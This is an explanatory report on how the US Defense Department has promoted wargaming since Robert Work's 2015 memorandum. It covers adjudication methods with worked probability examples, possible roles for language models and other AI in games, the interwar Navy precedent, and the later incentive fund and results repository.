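# Wargaming and AI in Pentagon guidance, from the 2015 Work memorandum to 2026

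## What a wargame is and where AI can enter it

A wargame is a representation of conflict in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences, without moving real forces. The US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, uses wargames to examine war plans, try out new ways of fighting and educate its officers. Its leaders have pressed for more and better games since February 2015, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work ordered a revival of wargaming in the memorandum "Wargaming and Innovation". More recently, parts of the department have begun using artificial intelligence in the games, often in the form of language models, which are trained on text and can write, answer questions and play a role.

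Wargaming is far older than the computer. In 1824 a Prussian lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz, demonstrated a map game called Kriegsspiel to the chief of the Prussian general staff. The general called it "training for war" and promised to recommend it to the whole army, as Walters (2021) recounts in *Wargaming in Professional Military Education*. The US Navy gamed extensively before the Second World War, and the department still credits those games with preparing the Navy for the Pacific campaign.

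Several department documents define "wargame" in slightly different ways. The definition used here comes from Joint Publication 5-0, the keystone doctrine for planning operations that involve more than one service. It says a wargame represents conflict or competition in an artificial environment, "in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, adopted that wording in *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023) and distinguished wargames from live exercises and from modelling and simulation.

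A live exercise moves actual troops, ships and aircraft, mostly to train them or to evaluate them. Wargame players move counters on a map or icons on a screen. The Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* points out that safety rules and real borders therefore do not limit what players may try. Players can also lose a carrier and then fight the same battle again.

Modelling and simulation is harder to separate from wargaming. A model represents a system in mathematical or logical form, and a simulation runs the model over time, usually to produce numbers. Many wargames use a simulation to work out the results of combat. But a wargame needs people to make decisions, whereas a simulation can run from start to finish without them. If software played both sides and no person made a choice, the event would be a simulation under the joint definition, however realistic the software's orders were.

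### Kinds of wargame

Analytic wargames are meant to teach the sponsor about a problem. In 2009, for example, the Naval War College ran a game comparing ways to organise the command of a naval task force, and the commander of the Pacific Fleet received the players' findings on the strengths and weaknesses of each. Educational wargames are meant to teach the players. The Naval War College also recognises "experiential" games, which let a staff practise an activity such as planning mine warfare. These also benefit the players, and CIMSEC, a website on maritime security, notes that such games usually produce no other result.

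An error by an AI tool does more harm in an analytic game than in a teaching game. In September 2025, three members of the Army War College described a student game about Taiwan in the college's online journal, War Room. A language model helped work out the results, and the faculty sometimes changed them on purpose, for instance to make students spend forces on recovering a disabled ship. Such changes are good teaching, but in an analytic game they would spoil the finding.

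Even a well-run analytic game does not predict. Officials told GAO that no single wargame should justify a major decision, and that games do not show leaders which weapons to buy or how many. Appleget, Kline and Burks accordingly treat wargaming as one part of a cycle of research, alongside computer combat simulations and other analysis. In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) reviewed a sample of declassified professional games, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors in them.

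Military staffs also use wargames when planning operations. A staff first develops several courses of action, or possible ways to carry out the mission. It then plays through each one as a sequence of friendly action, enemy reaction and friendly counteraction. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by instructors and students at the college, describes this routine. The purpose is analytic, but the game addresses the narrow question of where a course of action would fail, the planners are often the players, and the results go to a commander who may act on them.

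Wargaming overlaps with decision support in command. A decision-support tool is software that helps commanders or planners understand a situation, or generate and compare options, while people make the decisions. Software that works out how a course of action would fare against an enemy's reply is therefore decision support, whether the staff uses it in a classroom or a headquarters. According to *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), the Army has tried generative AI in both planning events and command-and-control exercises for several years. A policy on AI for "planning" may therefore concern wargaming without using the word, although a program that only lists options, with no enemy response to them, is not wargaming.

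### Who runs the games

No single office oversees all the department's wargames. GAO found in 2023 that two offices within the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the secretary's civilian staff, sponsored or ran games: the Office of Net Assessment, and Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation. On the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the J7 directorate is responsible for developing the joint force and runs a recurring series called the Globally Integrated Wargame. The J8 directorate, responsible for force structure and resources, runs political-military games for senior leaders and manages the department's shared wargaming fund and archive of wargame results.

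The services (Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) wargame the forces they have to organise, train and equip. Their role in planning those forces has grown since the department abolished its joint system for approving military requirements. War on the Rocks, a defence website, reports that new guidance directs the services to validate their own requirements against jointly designated operational problems. The combatant commands, which direct operations in a region such as the Indo-Pacific or a field such as transport, write the war plans and should wargame the courses of action in them.

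The war colleges teach senior officers and also run analytic games for outside sponsors. The Naval War College's gaming department runs about forty projects a year, mostly for Navy headquarters and major commands. The US Army War College's strategic games serve both education and research, according to its *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015). Contractors and federally funded research centres run many of the other games.

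### One turn, with numbers

A major analytic game at the Naval War College takes about nine months to prepare. The sponsor and the game team agree on the problem, a designer turns it into a game, and an analyst plans which data to collect. The players then divide into blue, their own side, and red, the adversary, which is played by the red cell. After each round of moves, someone or something decides what happened, a step called adjudication.

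In a hypothetical game, a blue naval force is trying to keep a strait open, and its commander fires eight missiles at a red destroyer. The adjudicator's table gives each missile an independent 0.3 chance of hitting. The expected number of hits is 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. The chance that all eight miss is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the chance of at least one hit is about 94%.

Suppose it takes three hits to put the destroyer out of action. An adjudicator who uses the expected value will round 2.4 down to two hits, so the destroyer will survive every time the turn is played. If the adjudicator rolls dice instead, the destroyer will be out of action in about 45% of plays and untouched in about 6%. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, calls the first method deterministic and the second stochastic. The argument for dice is that neither a model nor a commander can account for every variable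 in a real operation.

Suppose the dice give two hits. The destroyer is damaged but can still shoot, and red must reply. The red cell could withdraw the ship or fire back at the blue warships, but it chooses to fire at the tanker that refuels them, which blue has left without an escort. The adjudicator rules the tanker sunk. Blue has won the missile exchange but now has only enough fuel for two days.

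A red player thought of the tanker, which was not in the missile table. An opponent can think of some of the things a player would miss. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom the Naval War College quotes on the value of games, argued that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to him.

### Five jobs for a tool

Software could do five jobs in this game: prepare the scenario, play a side, adjudicate, record and analyse, and repeat the game many times. A call for "AI in wargaming" may refer to any of these jobs, which differ a good deal in difficulty and risk.

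Someone had to prepare the scenario before play began: the crisis in the strait, the two fleets, the ranges and the figure of 0.3. At the Naval War College, a naval intelligence representative leads this work. A language model can draft such material quickly, but it can also introduce a wrong number that the players may never notice. In the Army War College's Taiwan game, questions such as how far a carrier can travel in 72 hours came up repeatedly. Faculty concluded in War Room that games of this kind need agreed guides to what each force can do.

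An AI tool could play a side, for example by making red's choice about the tanker. Not every game has a live opponent. In a single-sided game, the control group reads enemy moves from a script. In what the Naval War College calls a "1½-sided" game, the control group invents them during play. Rival cells compete only in a two-sided game. A tool that played red could give more games an enemy that reacts. Skill at winning would be a poor measure of such a tool, because the blue players need an opponent that behaves as the real adversary might, including its mistakes and political limits.

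Turnitsa sorts several established methods of adjudication by how much freedom the umpires have. In rigid adjudication, the rules or the computer determine the outcome, which is fast until a player does something the rules do not cover. In free adjudication, experts decide, which handles surprises but takes time and lets in their biases. In semi-rigid adjudication, experts use a formal system but may depart from it. In open adjudication, the players argue the outcome among themselves, sometimes with a die roll at the end. Computers have long handled rigid adjudication. Language models make a version of semi-rigid adjudication possible because they can read an order in plain English and then consult a table.

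That does not necessarily make adjudication more trustworthy. Downes-Martin (2013) argued in *Adjudication* that adjudicators are the dominant players in a game and that designers are wrong to treat them as impartial controllers. He also found the common methods unreliable for novel problems with little experience or data, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict. Software does not solve either problem. Whoever wrote the rules, supplied the tables or phrased the instructions now has the adjudicator's influence, and the data are still missing. In a planning game at the Army staff college in November 2025, the language model acting as adjudicator had access to missile tables, but officers still had to raise the enemy's lethality because the model had underestimated the density of enemy missile salvos.

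An analytic game's success depends on recording and analysis. The sponsor needs to know why blue left the tanker alone, and the reason may have come up in a single remark. At present, data collectors and note-takers try to catch such remarks, and an analyst sifts them afterwards. *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery*, a 2025 talk at the training and simulation conference ITEC, proposed using language models to summarise discussion as it happens, pick out the key decisions and search an archive of past games. Recording and analysis is probably the easiest of the five jobs to check, since anyone can compare a summary with the transcript.

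Computers are best at repetition, but its results are also the easiest to over-read. A thousand runs of the missile attack would show the spread of outcomes, while a single roll of the dice shows only one, but they would not show whether the table was right. Suppose all eight missiles depend on the same targeting report, which is correct half the time, and that each hits with probability 0.6 if the report is correct and never if it is wrong. Each missile still has a 0.3 chance of hitting, and the expected number of hits is still 2.4, but the chance of at least one hit drops from 94% to 50%. A million runs of the original version would still give about 94%, because every run assumes that the missiles hit or miss independently.

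In the staff college game, two groups of officers completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand managed one or two. The model also ran hundreds of random trials within each turn, and the article in Small Wars Journal equates the nine turns with 900 played by hand. The time saved is useful to a planning staff, but the figure of 900 counts random trials. The officers made only nine turns' worth of decisions, and decisions are what a wargame is about. To repeat those as well, software would have to play the sides in place of people.

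### Three kinds of software

A scripted simulation follows rules that programmers wrote in advance. A classic example is the Lanchester equations, first devised to study air warfare in the First World War. In their best-known form, each side's losses in a time step are proportional to the other side's remaining strength. If 100 blue aircraft meet 80 red ones and each shoots down 0.05 of an enemy per step, blue loses four in the first step and red loses five. Anyone can inspect such a rule and dispute it. Turnitsa notes that the hard part is getting the factors right. A scripted red side also won't take the tanker into account unless a programmer included it in the rules.

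A learning system trained for one game finds its own moves by playing an enormous number of rounds, often against copies of itself, and adjusting to favour whatever led to a win. Such systems have rivalled or beaten the best human players at Go and the computer game StarCraft. A system of this kind might well discover the attack on the tanker if its simulator included tankers and fuel affected the outcome. It needs both a simulator and a clear score to pursue in order to learn. If the designers change the forces or the rules, it may have to train again.

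A language model needs no training for the particular game. It can read blue's written order, respond as a red admiral and explain its reasons, which suits it to political and strategic games that never had firm rules. It is weaker at keeping track of the game and its rules. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports a November 2025 experiment in which AI took part in all aspects of a wargame. In one trial, the AI produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In a later trial, it followed the rules much better when they were given in a structured format. The staff college's instructors had already used a similar remedy, giving their model probability tables, a map grid and a fixed format for orders.

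Designers can also combine the three. A language model might turn blue's order into inputs for a scripted simulation, let the simulation compute the hits, and write up the result for the players. The arithmetic is then as reliable as the simulation, but someone still has to justify the 0.3 figure. A system that carries out a series of steps like this towards a goal, with little human direction, is called an AI agent.

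## The 2015 memoranda

Robert Work's order to revive wargaming grew out of the Defense Innovation Initiative, a wider programme that Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel had launched three months earlier. Hagel set it up in a memorandum to senior officials on 15 November 2014 and put Work in charge. Its aim was to keep the United States militarily ahead while money for defence was tight. *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reproduces the memorandum's six points. One was a "reinvigorated wargaming effort" to develop and test other ways of reaching the country's strategic objectives. Others covered new operational concepts, or ways of using forces, and a long-range research programme to find breakthrough weapons.

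In a speech the same day, Hagel said he hoped to find new technologies in fields including robotics, autonomous systems and big data. The initiative thus included both wargaming and new technology from the start, but as separate efforts, and none of the six points proposed using the technology in the games.

A month later Robert Rubel, a retired Navy captain who had run the Naval War College's gaming department, replied to Hagel in *Wargaming for Innovation* (2014). Rubel wrote that every service already had a robust wargaming programme, so Hagel either wanted more games above the level of the services or doubted that the services gamed objectively. Rubel had seen grounds for that doubt in 2003, when he directed a game about future forces and tried to limit what those forces could do. One service threatened to pull out unless he allowed certain "advanced" concepts.

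Rubel also complained that sponsors supplied a topic and funding and then waited for answers, and he found it hard to think of a recent game that had not been declared a success. He thought that money alone would almost guarantee failure. He wanted senior leaders to help design games, and the department to create its own wargaming organisation or at least a board to oversee the work.

### The Work memorandum

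Work issued "Wargaming and Innovation" on 9 February 2015. He wrote that wargaming had "atrophied" and that the department had to "reinvigorate, institutionalize, and systematize" it. CSIAC (2016), a journal issue on wargaming from a department-sponsored information centre, quotes his reasons. He wanted games to help the department pursue a third offset strategy, avoid operational and technological surprise, and make the best use of limited resources. The third offset strategy, announced in 2014, was the department's effort to regain a military advantage through new technology and new ways of fighting.

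He particularly wanted games on problems that cross combatant command boundaries. When each command games only its own plans, conflicts between those plans can be missed. Two plans might each succeed in their own games while relying on the same tanker aircraft, and only a game that included both regions would expose the shortage.

Work sorted the games by time horizon. Defense News, which reported on the internal memorandum before most of the effort had begun, lists the three horizons as the next five years, five to fifteen years, and more than fifteen years. The services helped lead the games for the nearest horizon, according to *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank, led those for the most distant.

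Each horizon calls for a different kind of game. The department plans its spending about five years ahead, so a near-term game can use forces that exist or that the services have already arranged to buy. A game set ten years out can still inform the choice of the next ship or missile. Beyond fifteen years, the designer has to invent much of both sides' equipment.

Work described a similar division of labour for technology at a public forum in November 2015, in a conversation that the department published as *Reagan Defense Forum*. One office looked for new uses for weapons already in the force, a set of reviews covered investments for the following years, and the long-range research programme looked twenty or thirty years ahead. The three agreed about 70 to 75 per cent of the time, which gave Work confidence.

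The Office of Net Assessment suited the longest horizon because its job was to think about the distant future without defending any service's budget. In June 2015 the Secretary of Defense told its director in *Guidance* (2015) that he wanted the office's "unfiltered insights", especially when they challenged his own thinking. The first task he set was to compare American military capabilities with those of other countries and assess where the trends were heading.

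Rubel found in 2003 that long-term games are easy to distort, because planners tend to base their own side's future on their hopes and extrapolate the adversary's from current trends. He proposed that the two sides take turns building their forces. Blue receives a limited budget and chooses from a menu of weapons under development. Red sees those choices and spends its own budget in response, then blue responds to red, and the turns continue until they reach the year in which the game is set. The resulting forces may still be wrong, but each side has had to respond to an opponent and stay within a budget. CNAS judged in 2022 that the games that followed Work's memorandum had neglected both the middle and long term.

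Work wrote that wargaming "cannot stand apart from the budget process". The department uses that process, known as Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), to decide what to buy. He called a wargaming summit for March 2015, with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs as co-chair, and expected the results to affect the fiscal year 2017 budget.

The department was due to send the 2017 budget to Congress early in 2016. A major game takes months to prepare, so one that began with the summit could hardly have finished before the main budget decisions. The first budget therefore had to rely on smaller games or existing results. Stephen Welby, who led the long-range research programme, was less confident than Work that the programme would influence the 2017 budget.

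Work also asked for outside expertise from the defence industry and commercial companies, and demanded red teaming, in which people try to think as the adversary would and attack their own side's plans. Only one passage of the memorandum covers professional military education (PME), the schooling of officers at staff and war colleges. Work returned to PME in December, when he asked more questions than he gave orders.

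### The May memoranda

On 5 May 2015, Secretary of the Navy Ray Mabus sent the chief of naval operations and the commandant of the Marine Corps a two-page memorandum, *Wargaming* (2015). Mabus described wargaming as a way to question existing practices and develop operational concepts in a "risk-friendly environment". He ordered a series of small analytic games for 2016 and 2017, involving junior officers as well as senior leaders, and told the services to ensure that wargaming influenced the budget process. He also revived a set of technology games at the Office of Naval Research and asked for an online community for anyone in the Navy or Marine Corps interested in wargaming. The services had until 30 September to produce a plan.

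The decision to hold a series of small games was sensible. One game follows one path through a problem, and a single large event pressures everyone to come up with a big idea. A commentary in War on the Rocks made the same case for funding series of games, adding that results become more credible when different groups of players reach them.

Mabus was also the most specific of the 2015 leaders about tools. He told the Navy and Marine Corps to bring "emerging technology, probabilistic models, and data analytics" into their games. Probabilistic models would help umpires decide outcomes by chance, as in the earlier missile example. Data analytics was apparently meant for use after play, since Mabus also wanted a way to share insights across the department and, in particular, to compare events over time.

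Rubel had condemned a very similar comparison five months earlier. Organisations run games for different reasons and by different methods, he argued, so pooling their results for statistical analysis finds meaning that is not there. If blue loses a carrier in twelve of twenty games, for example, 60 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the risk, because some designers may have sunk the carrier at the start to see how blue would cope, while others may have ruled out attacks on it to keep the game going. An archive can still help people find out who has gamed a problem and what they noticed, but it supports statistics only when the games share a design, as those in a planned series might.

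On 8 May, Work sent a second memorandum, "Wargaming Summit Way Ahead", to the leaders of the military departments and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He wrote that the country was entering "a critical period" after thirteen years of war, and that leaders were already making spending decisions that wargames ought to inform. Pellerin (2015) reported in an official news story, *Work: Wargaming Critical in Dynamic Security Environment*, that the memorandum contained three initiatives to align wargaming and the department's decisions.

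The first was a central repository where organisations would post their results and announce coming games. The second was the Defense Wargaming Alignment Group, which would tell wargamers what senior leaders wanted to know and report the findings to them. Work also wanted better ways to include allies and share results with them. In February he had mostly wanted the department to run more and better games, but by May he was also trying to make sure that people read the reports.

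In December 2015 Work and General Paul Selva, by then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered every organisation to update the repository each month with planned games and the insights from finished ones. The department also set up a fund of $10 million a year for games on its leaders' priorities. These measures remained in place after Work left office, though in 2023 GAO still found barriers to obtaining wargame data.

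### The lesson of the 1920s and 1930s

Work and Selva explained the policy to the public on 8 December 2015 in *Revitalizing Wargaming is Necessary to Be Prepared for Future Wars*, an article in War on the Rocks. The article starts with the years between the world wars, when armed forces had to make sense of radar, aircraft carriers, tanks and better radios without knowing what the next war would look like. They had little money, and games were cheap. Students and faculty at the Naval War College used them to study carrier task forces and how to supply a fleet across the Pacific. Marines at Quantico gamed amphibious landings, and the Army War College gamed the use of tanks and artillery.

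In the article, Work and Selva describe games as only one part of a cycle. The services tested ideas from the games in exercises with real ships and troops, using stand-ins for equipment that did not yet exist. They then applied what they learned to new games. Work and Selva credit this cycle with producing requirements for new weapons and shaping the design of the force.

To show that it mattered, they compared three communities within the US Navy. Naval aviators had explored many possible uses for carriers, including operations independent of the battleships, and within six months of entering the war they won the Battle of Midway. Submariners had practised scouting for the battle fleet. Policy discouraged them from considering independent operations, and they were unprepared when the Navy ordered them to sink Japanese merchant ships. The surface fleet's games had missed Japan's long-range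 torpedoes and its preference for fighting at night, and its cruisers and destroyers suffered badly in the early battles.

Work and Selva saw the same combination of fast technological change and tight budgets in 2015. They acknowledged that the department already ran many good games, but their review had found no coordination among wargamers and no direct link between the games' findings and what the department bought. People who could have acted on a finding generally did not know about it.

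### How far the history supports the policy

The comparison of the three communities is the best evidence in the article, because all three served in the same navy and fought the same enemy. It is weaker evidence for wargaming in particular. Work and Selva praise the aviators' "experimentation and exercises", and at the Reagan forum Work also attributed the victory at Midway to "these experiments and exercises". Games probably contributed, but the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of years of flying real aircraft from ships. American codebreakers also helped the aviators win at Midway by working out where the Japanese would strike.

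The submariners and the surface fleet had also wargamed, but they had gamed the wrong things or accepted limits on what they could consider. Their record therefore supports better games more than it supports more games. Even better games would not have solved everything. Work said at the forum that on the day after Pearl Harbor the submarine force had a good boat, a "crappy torpedo" and commanders whom the Navy had trained as scouts. A game with a bold red cell might have led someone to ask what would happen if the policy on merchant shipping changed. It would not have revealed that the torpedo was bad, because the umpire would have used a table based on a working torpedo, so the Navy would still have needed test firings.

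Japan had wargamed the Midway operation before losing the battle. Rubel recounts that a junior Japanese officer, playing the Americans, placed a task force north-east of Midway. Admiral Yamamoto's staff ignored this warning, which proved correct, because they did not believe that the American commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, would be so aggressive or prescient.

Work and Selva repeat Nimitz's famous testimonial for wargaming, the best known of all. He said after the war that the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so often that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. But by Work and Selva's own account, the surface fleet failed to anticipate the enemy's torpedoes or tactics, so the remark can't be literally true. It is better read as praise for the breadth of the college's games than as a record of what the players foresaw.

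Selective use of famous cases is a problem among both champions and critics of wargaming. Bartels (2016), in *Getting the Most Out of Your Wargame*, complained that writing for people who commission games dwelt too much on particular historical ones. Champions cite the interwar Navy, while critics cite Millennium Challenge, a huge event that Joint Forces Command held in 2002. Rubel, who was there, thought the command had given it too many purposes. It was meant to explore a new concept for rapid operations and to train thousands of troops in the field, and the needs of the training distorted the game.

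An audience member at the Reagan forum raised that kind of conflict with Work. If the enemy sinks the fleet early in an exercise, the organisers may have to refloat it so that its crews can get their training. The questioner asked how the department could let the opposing force do what a real enemy would do. Work replied that the interwar Navy had held fleet concentrations each year with a lot of slack for experiments, whereas today's forces were going as fast as they could. He wanted to free up more time. His answer weakens the analogy with the interwar Navy, because the cycle of games and exercises that he admired depended on spare time that his own forces did not have. It also left the question about the opposing force largely unanswered.

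There is better evidence for the narrower claim that wargames exposed a flaw in an existing strategy. Rubel credits the Naval War College's games with revealing that sending the fleet straight to relieve the Philippines risked disaster. Officers with authority accepted the finding and acted on it, and planners then developed a slower advance through the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific. The games did not predict the war or determine the new strategy.

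The interwar Navy also brought ideas from the school to the fleet by sending the people who had them. Joseph Reeves used games to develop ideas for carrier aviation as head of the college's tactics department, then moved to the experimental carrier USS Langley in 1925. Norwood and Jensen cite his move in *Wargaming the Third Offset Strategy* (2016) as an example of how games and fleet experiments can inform each other.

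Read this way, the history supports several things that Work asked for. An active red cell and senior leaders who hear the results both address failures that happened. The repository and the alignment group partly do so too, although archiving a report is a weak substitute for assigning Reeves to a carrier. The history offers less support for tying games closely to the budget. Work and Selva seem to have recognised the difficulty, because in their article they wanted games to inform the budget process but "thrive outside" it, so that bureaucratic pressure could not subvert them. A service has more reason to rig a game when the result might lose it an aircraft programme than when the game decides nothing. Neither the February memorandum, which insists on the link to the budget, nor the article's compromise explains who would protect such a game from the services taking part in it.

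The interwar example is arguably most relevant to education. Work and Selva noted that officers returning to the schools as instructors all learned to run a wargame, and that constant movement between school and fleet produced good wargamers who often became good commanders. In 2015, by contrast, wargaming courses were mostly electives. Work and Selva asked whether the colleges should build their curricula around games, and whether wargaming should be part of initial training for new recruits, who had grown up with multiplayer video games. "We have not yet answered these questions," they wrote. The department addressed officer education in later policies.

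### Why the players had to be people

Work and Selva insisted that people must make the decisions in a wargame. They argued that war is about human judgement under danger and uncertainty, against an enemy who is also thinking. Having human players choose their actions based on what they expect an adversary to do is therefore "essential to effective wargames". They thought this separated wargames from typical mathematical and campaign models, which largely try to exclude changing human choices.

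Work and Selva's second reason was that a player can make a critical mistake, live with the consequences, try something else and eventually get it right. They recommended repeating a difficult step as many times as it takes to find a solution. They also wanted a red team that knew the adversary's thinking and capabilities and would exploit any weakness. A commander who loses to such an opponent learns something that a printed result would probably not teach.

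The second reason is stronger. If officers are meant to learn by making decisions, software that decides for them defeats the purpose, however capable it is. The first reason is partly a claim about what models can do. That claim was safe in 2015, when no program could read an order in plain English and reply as a plausible enemy commander, but it would need new evidence if one could. Even then, the second reason would apply more strongly to blue than to red, because replacing blue's players removes the people who are supposed to learn, while replacing red's players removes only their opponent.

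Work and Selva wanted the consequences of a move to depend, where possible, on how weapons and sensors actually perform, and not only on human judgement. They wanted "a rigorous adjudication process" that draws on the best analysis and professional opinion. Of the five jobs software could do in a wargame, they therefore ruled out only playing blue or red. They left room for software in adjudication and had no objection in principle to using it to prepare scenarios, record play or repeat a calculation.

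The February memorandum is just as permissive and brief. It calls for modelling and simulation "where feasible" and does not mention AI. Mabus's phrase "emerging technology" could have covered AI, but he did not name it, and his two examples were ordinary statistical tools.

Wargamers of the time had reasons to keep computers in a supporting role. Rubel told his staff at the Naval War College that if they could not design a game as a manual board game, they should not bring in technology. He was thinking of the college's Global games of 1998 to 2001, which were meant to explore how networks help commanders. The organisers put a lot of money and new equipment into them. The games produced one useful product, a web-based system for tracking a situation, which an admiral used in the opening phase of the war in Afghanistan. But so much technology obscured the purpose of the games, and the Navy's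 vice chief halted the series.

John Lawson, a contractor for the Marine Corps modelling office, gave similar advice to modellers in CSIAC's journal in 2016. He wrote that wargames range from qualitative ones, in which a simulation might have no role, to quantitative ones, in which it might be central. He told the modellers that whoever runs the game, "it should not be you". He also feared that standard software would lead people to think alike.

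### AI as a subject for games

Although Work did not mention AI in the memorandum, he put it at the centre of a speech about the third offset strategy at CNAS on 14 December 2015, six days after the wargaming article appeared. The transcript, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), starts with the 1950s, when the United States offset the larger Soviet forces in Europe with small nuclear weapons for use on the battlefield. The threat to use them lost its credibility once the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal. From the 1970s the United States turned instead to guided weapons that rarely missed, along with the sensors and networks to direct them. By 2015 Russia and China were building such weapons too, so Work wanted a third offset.

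He expected advances in AI and autonomy to make it possible. The strategy had five building blocks:

- learning machines, for tasks such as spotting signs of an attack or stopping a cyberattack too fast for people to follow;
- human-machine collaboration, in which a computer helps a person make better decisions;
- assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics for infantry;
- human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed systems fight together;
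- autonomous weapons that can keep working under electronic and cyber attack.

Work said in Brussels the following spring that AI would empower people and would not make independent decisions to use lethal force (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*).

Work said at CNAS that the third offset would "rely initially on wargaming experimentation and demonstration". These activities were meant to test whether the five building blocks were sound, and he expected the 2017 budget to include roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for them together. Most of that money was clearly not for wargames, since the department's dedicated wargaming fund, at $10 million a year, would have been less than 0.1 per cent of it.

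One of Work's examples shows what such a game would involve. Blue fires seven missiles at a group of enemy ships. One missile flies high, observes how the ships defend themselves and sends anything new to a learning network. The network generates a response, a commander approves a change, and Blue fires the next seven missiles with improved software.

To play this out, an umpire has to decide how much better the second salvo is. Three hits would put the hypothetical destroyer from the earlier example out of action. If each of seven missiles has an independent 0.3 chance of hitting, the salvo disables the ship about 35 per cent of the time. If the learning network raises each missile's chance to 0.4, the figure is about 58 per cent. The umpire's guess that an AI system nobody has built would add 0.1 to each missile's chance would therefore turn a probable failure into a probable success. Work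 admitted that many people in the department doubted they could perfect such a network or protect it from attack. A game could show what a commander might do with a network that worked, but the umpire would still be assuming the 0.4.

Rubel warns more broadly that games can uncover flaws in a concept but cannot validate it. A game about the learning network might reveal, before anyone spent billions, that red would jam the high-flying missile first. Showing that the network could learn between salvos would require engineering work and live tests.

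In 2015 AI was therefore a subject for wargames. Neither Work's CNAS speech nor his article with Selva proposed using AI to run them, although his thinking about AI came close to that idea. He often told the story of a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs using three personal computers beat both grandmasters and machines. He concluded that a person with a computer can outplay either alone. A wargame would have been a low-risk way to try the same partnership, with a program suggesting moves to a blue commander who could reject them.

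His doubts about full automation also resemble the article's case for human players. At the Reagan forum he warned that automated systems use "algorithms based on old data", while a thinking adversary keeps changing strategy. That is a good reason to distrust a program that plays red after learning only from past wars, but not to keep a program from helping the red cell look for moves it has missed.

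The first detailed proposals for gaming the third offset kept to the same division. In October 2016, Norwood and Jensen, two Army officers on a strategic studies staff, objected that most discussion of the strategy had focused on technology. They wanted the Joint Staff and the military colleges to design games that placed the new capabilities, including AI and robotics, in campaigns linked to current war plans. Students would play the games and research new concepts with their teachers. Online software would then collect criticism and refinements from a much larger group of soldiers, academics and perhaps members of the public, while units tried the ideas in the field.

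## Money, records and oversight, 2015 to 2026

In the 2015 revival, the department's wargamers got a fund for games, an archive of results and a regular meeting. In August 2017 the Studies, Analysis and Gaming Division, part of the Joint Staff's J8 directorate, took over the fund and the archive. A year later the division's leaders reported that both were working. When GAO auditors examined the archive for their 2023 report, they found that some wargaming officials had never heard of it.

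### What the fund paid for

The Wargaming Incentive Fund had $10 million a year. Organisations within the department applied for a share, and the Joint Staff favoured games on subjects that mattered to senior leaders. Most awards were between $200,000 and $500,000, according to GAO, and about half of the requests succeeded. Awards of that size would let the fund support between 20 and 50 games a year. About 60 per cent of the money went to contracts with federally funded research centres, which designed and ran games, and the rest covered other costs such as travel.

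From early on, requests exceeded the available money. By August 2018 the gaming division had funded 73 activities and turned down 50 requests, as two of its leaders wrote in Defense One's *Better Wargaming Is Helping the US Military Navigate a Turbulent Era*. Requests had risen by 24 per cent between fiscal years 2016 and 2017, and by another 15 per cent the year after. The division gave applicants guiding questions, a sample cost justification and examples of acceptable and unacceptable proposals.

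The fund could pay for games on problems that no organisation saw as its responsibility. In fiscal year 2022 it received an extra $3 million for games on climate change. Officials told GAO that the subject fitted no traditional organisational role and had no clear place in budgets or combat planning.

US Transportation Command, which moves forces and supplies for the other commands, used the fund for its first games about operating under attack. Its commander, General Darren McDew, told senators that the games had changed how the command planned for losses, cyberattacks and mobilisation. The command also began planning for losing access to important transport hubs, including its own. Most results of funded games are classified, and McDew's testimony contains the clearest public example of games changing a plan.

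### The archive and the meeting

The Wargaming Repository was on the department's secret-level network, open to any department personnel who could log in. In 2018 it held more than 750 entries for finished and planned games. More than 600 included a summary of results, but only about one in seven had a full report. Someone designing a game about satellites could look up nearly twenty earlier games on space, read which methods had gone wrong and find out whom to call.

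In 2018 the Defense Wargaming Alignment Group sent more than 500 officials a monthly report with highlights from finished games and a list of upcoming ones. Officials could also join a secure video conference every two weeks, where sponsors presented findings. By 2023 the video conference had become a monthly conference call with voluntary attendance. Some officials told GAO that the calls helped them collaborate and get money from the fund. Others attended less often because the calls focused on running the fund, from which they expected no money.

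A voluntary call can pass on senior leaders' questions, as Work had wanted, but it can't make anyone take them up.

### The Joint Staff's evaluation of 2018

In 2018 senior leaders asked what return they were getting on the fund and the repository. Colonel Garrett Heath, who led the gaming division, and the analyst Oleg Svet published an answer through the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. They had the complaints of the department's 2015 review in mind, and asked whether organisations were posting lessons that others read and whether funded games matched leaders' priorities and involved those leaders.

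An analysis of sharing through the repository found that more than 800 officials from four services had viewed its entries over 14,000 times, and that 73 per cent of the views came from organisations that had not run the game in question.

For the question about priorities, they took the 54 wargames that the fund had supported between May 2016 and August 2018 and compared their scenarios with the National Defense Strategy of January 2018. China or Russia featured in 68 per cent of the scenarios, and what the article calls rogue states in another 24 per cent. Senior leaders received briefings on 52 of the 54 games. Generals, admirals or senior civilian executives took part in 32 per cent. (The 73 activities in the Defense One article included workshops and training teams, which probably explains most of the gap between the two totals.)

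The figures on sharing are good evidence that people used the repository to learn about other organisations' games. They do not cover games that nobody posted or how readers used what they read.

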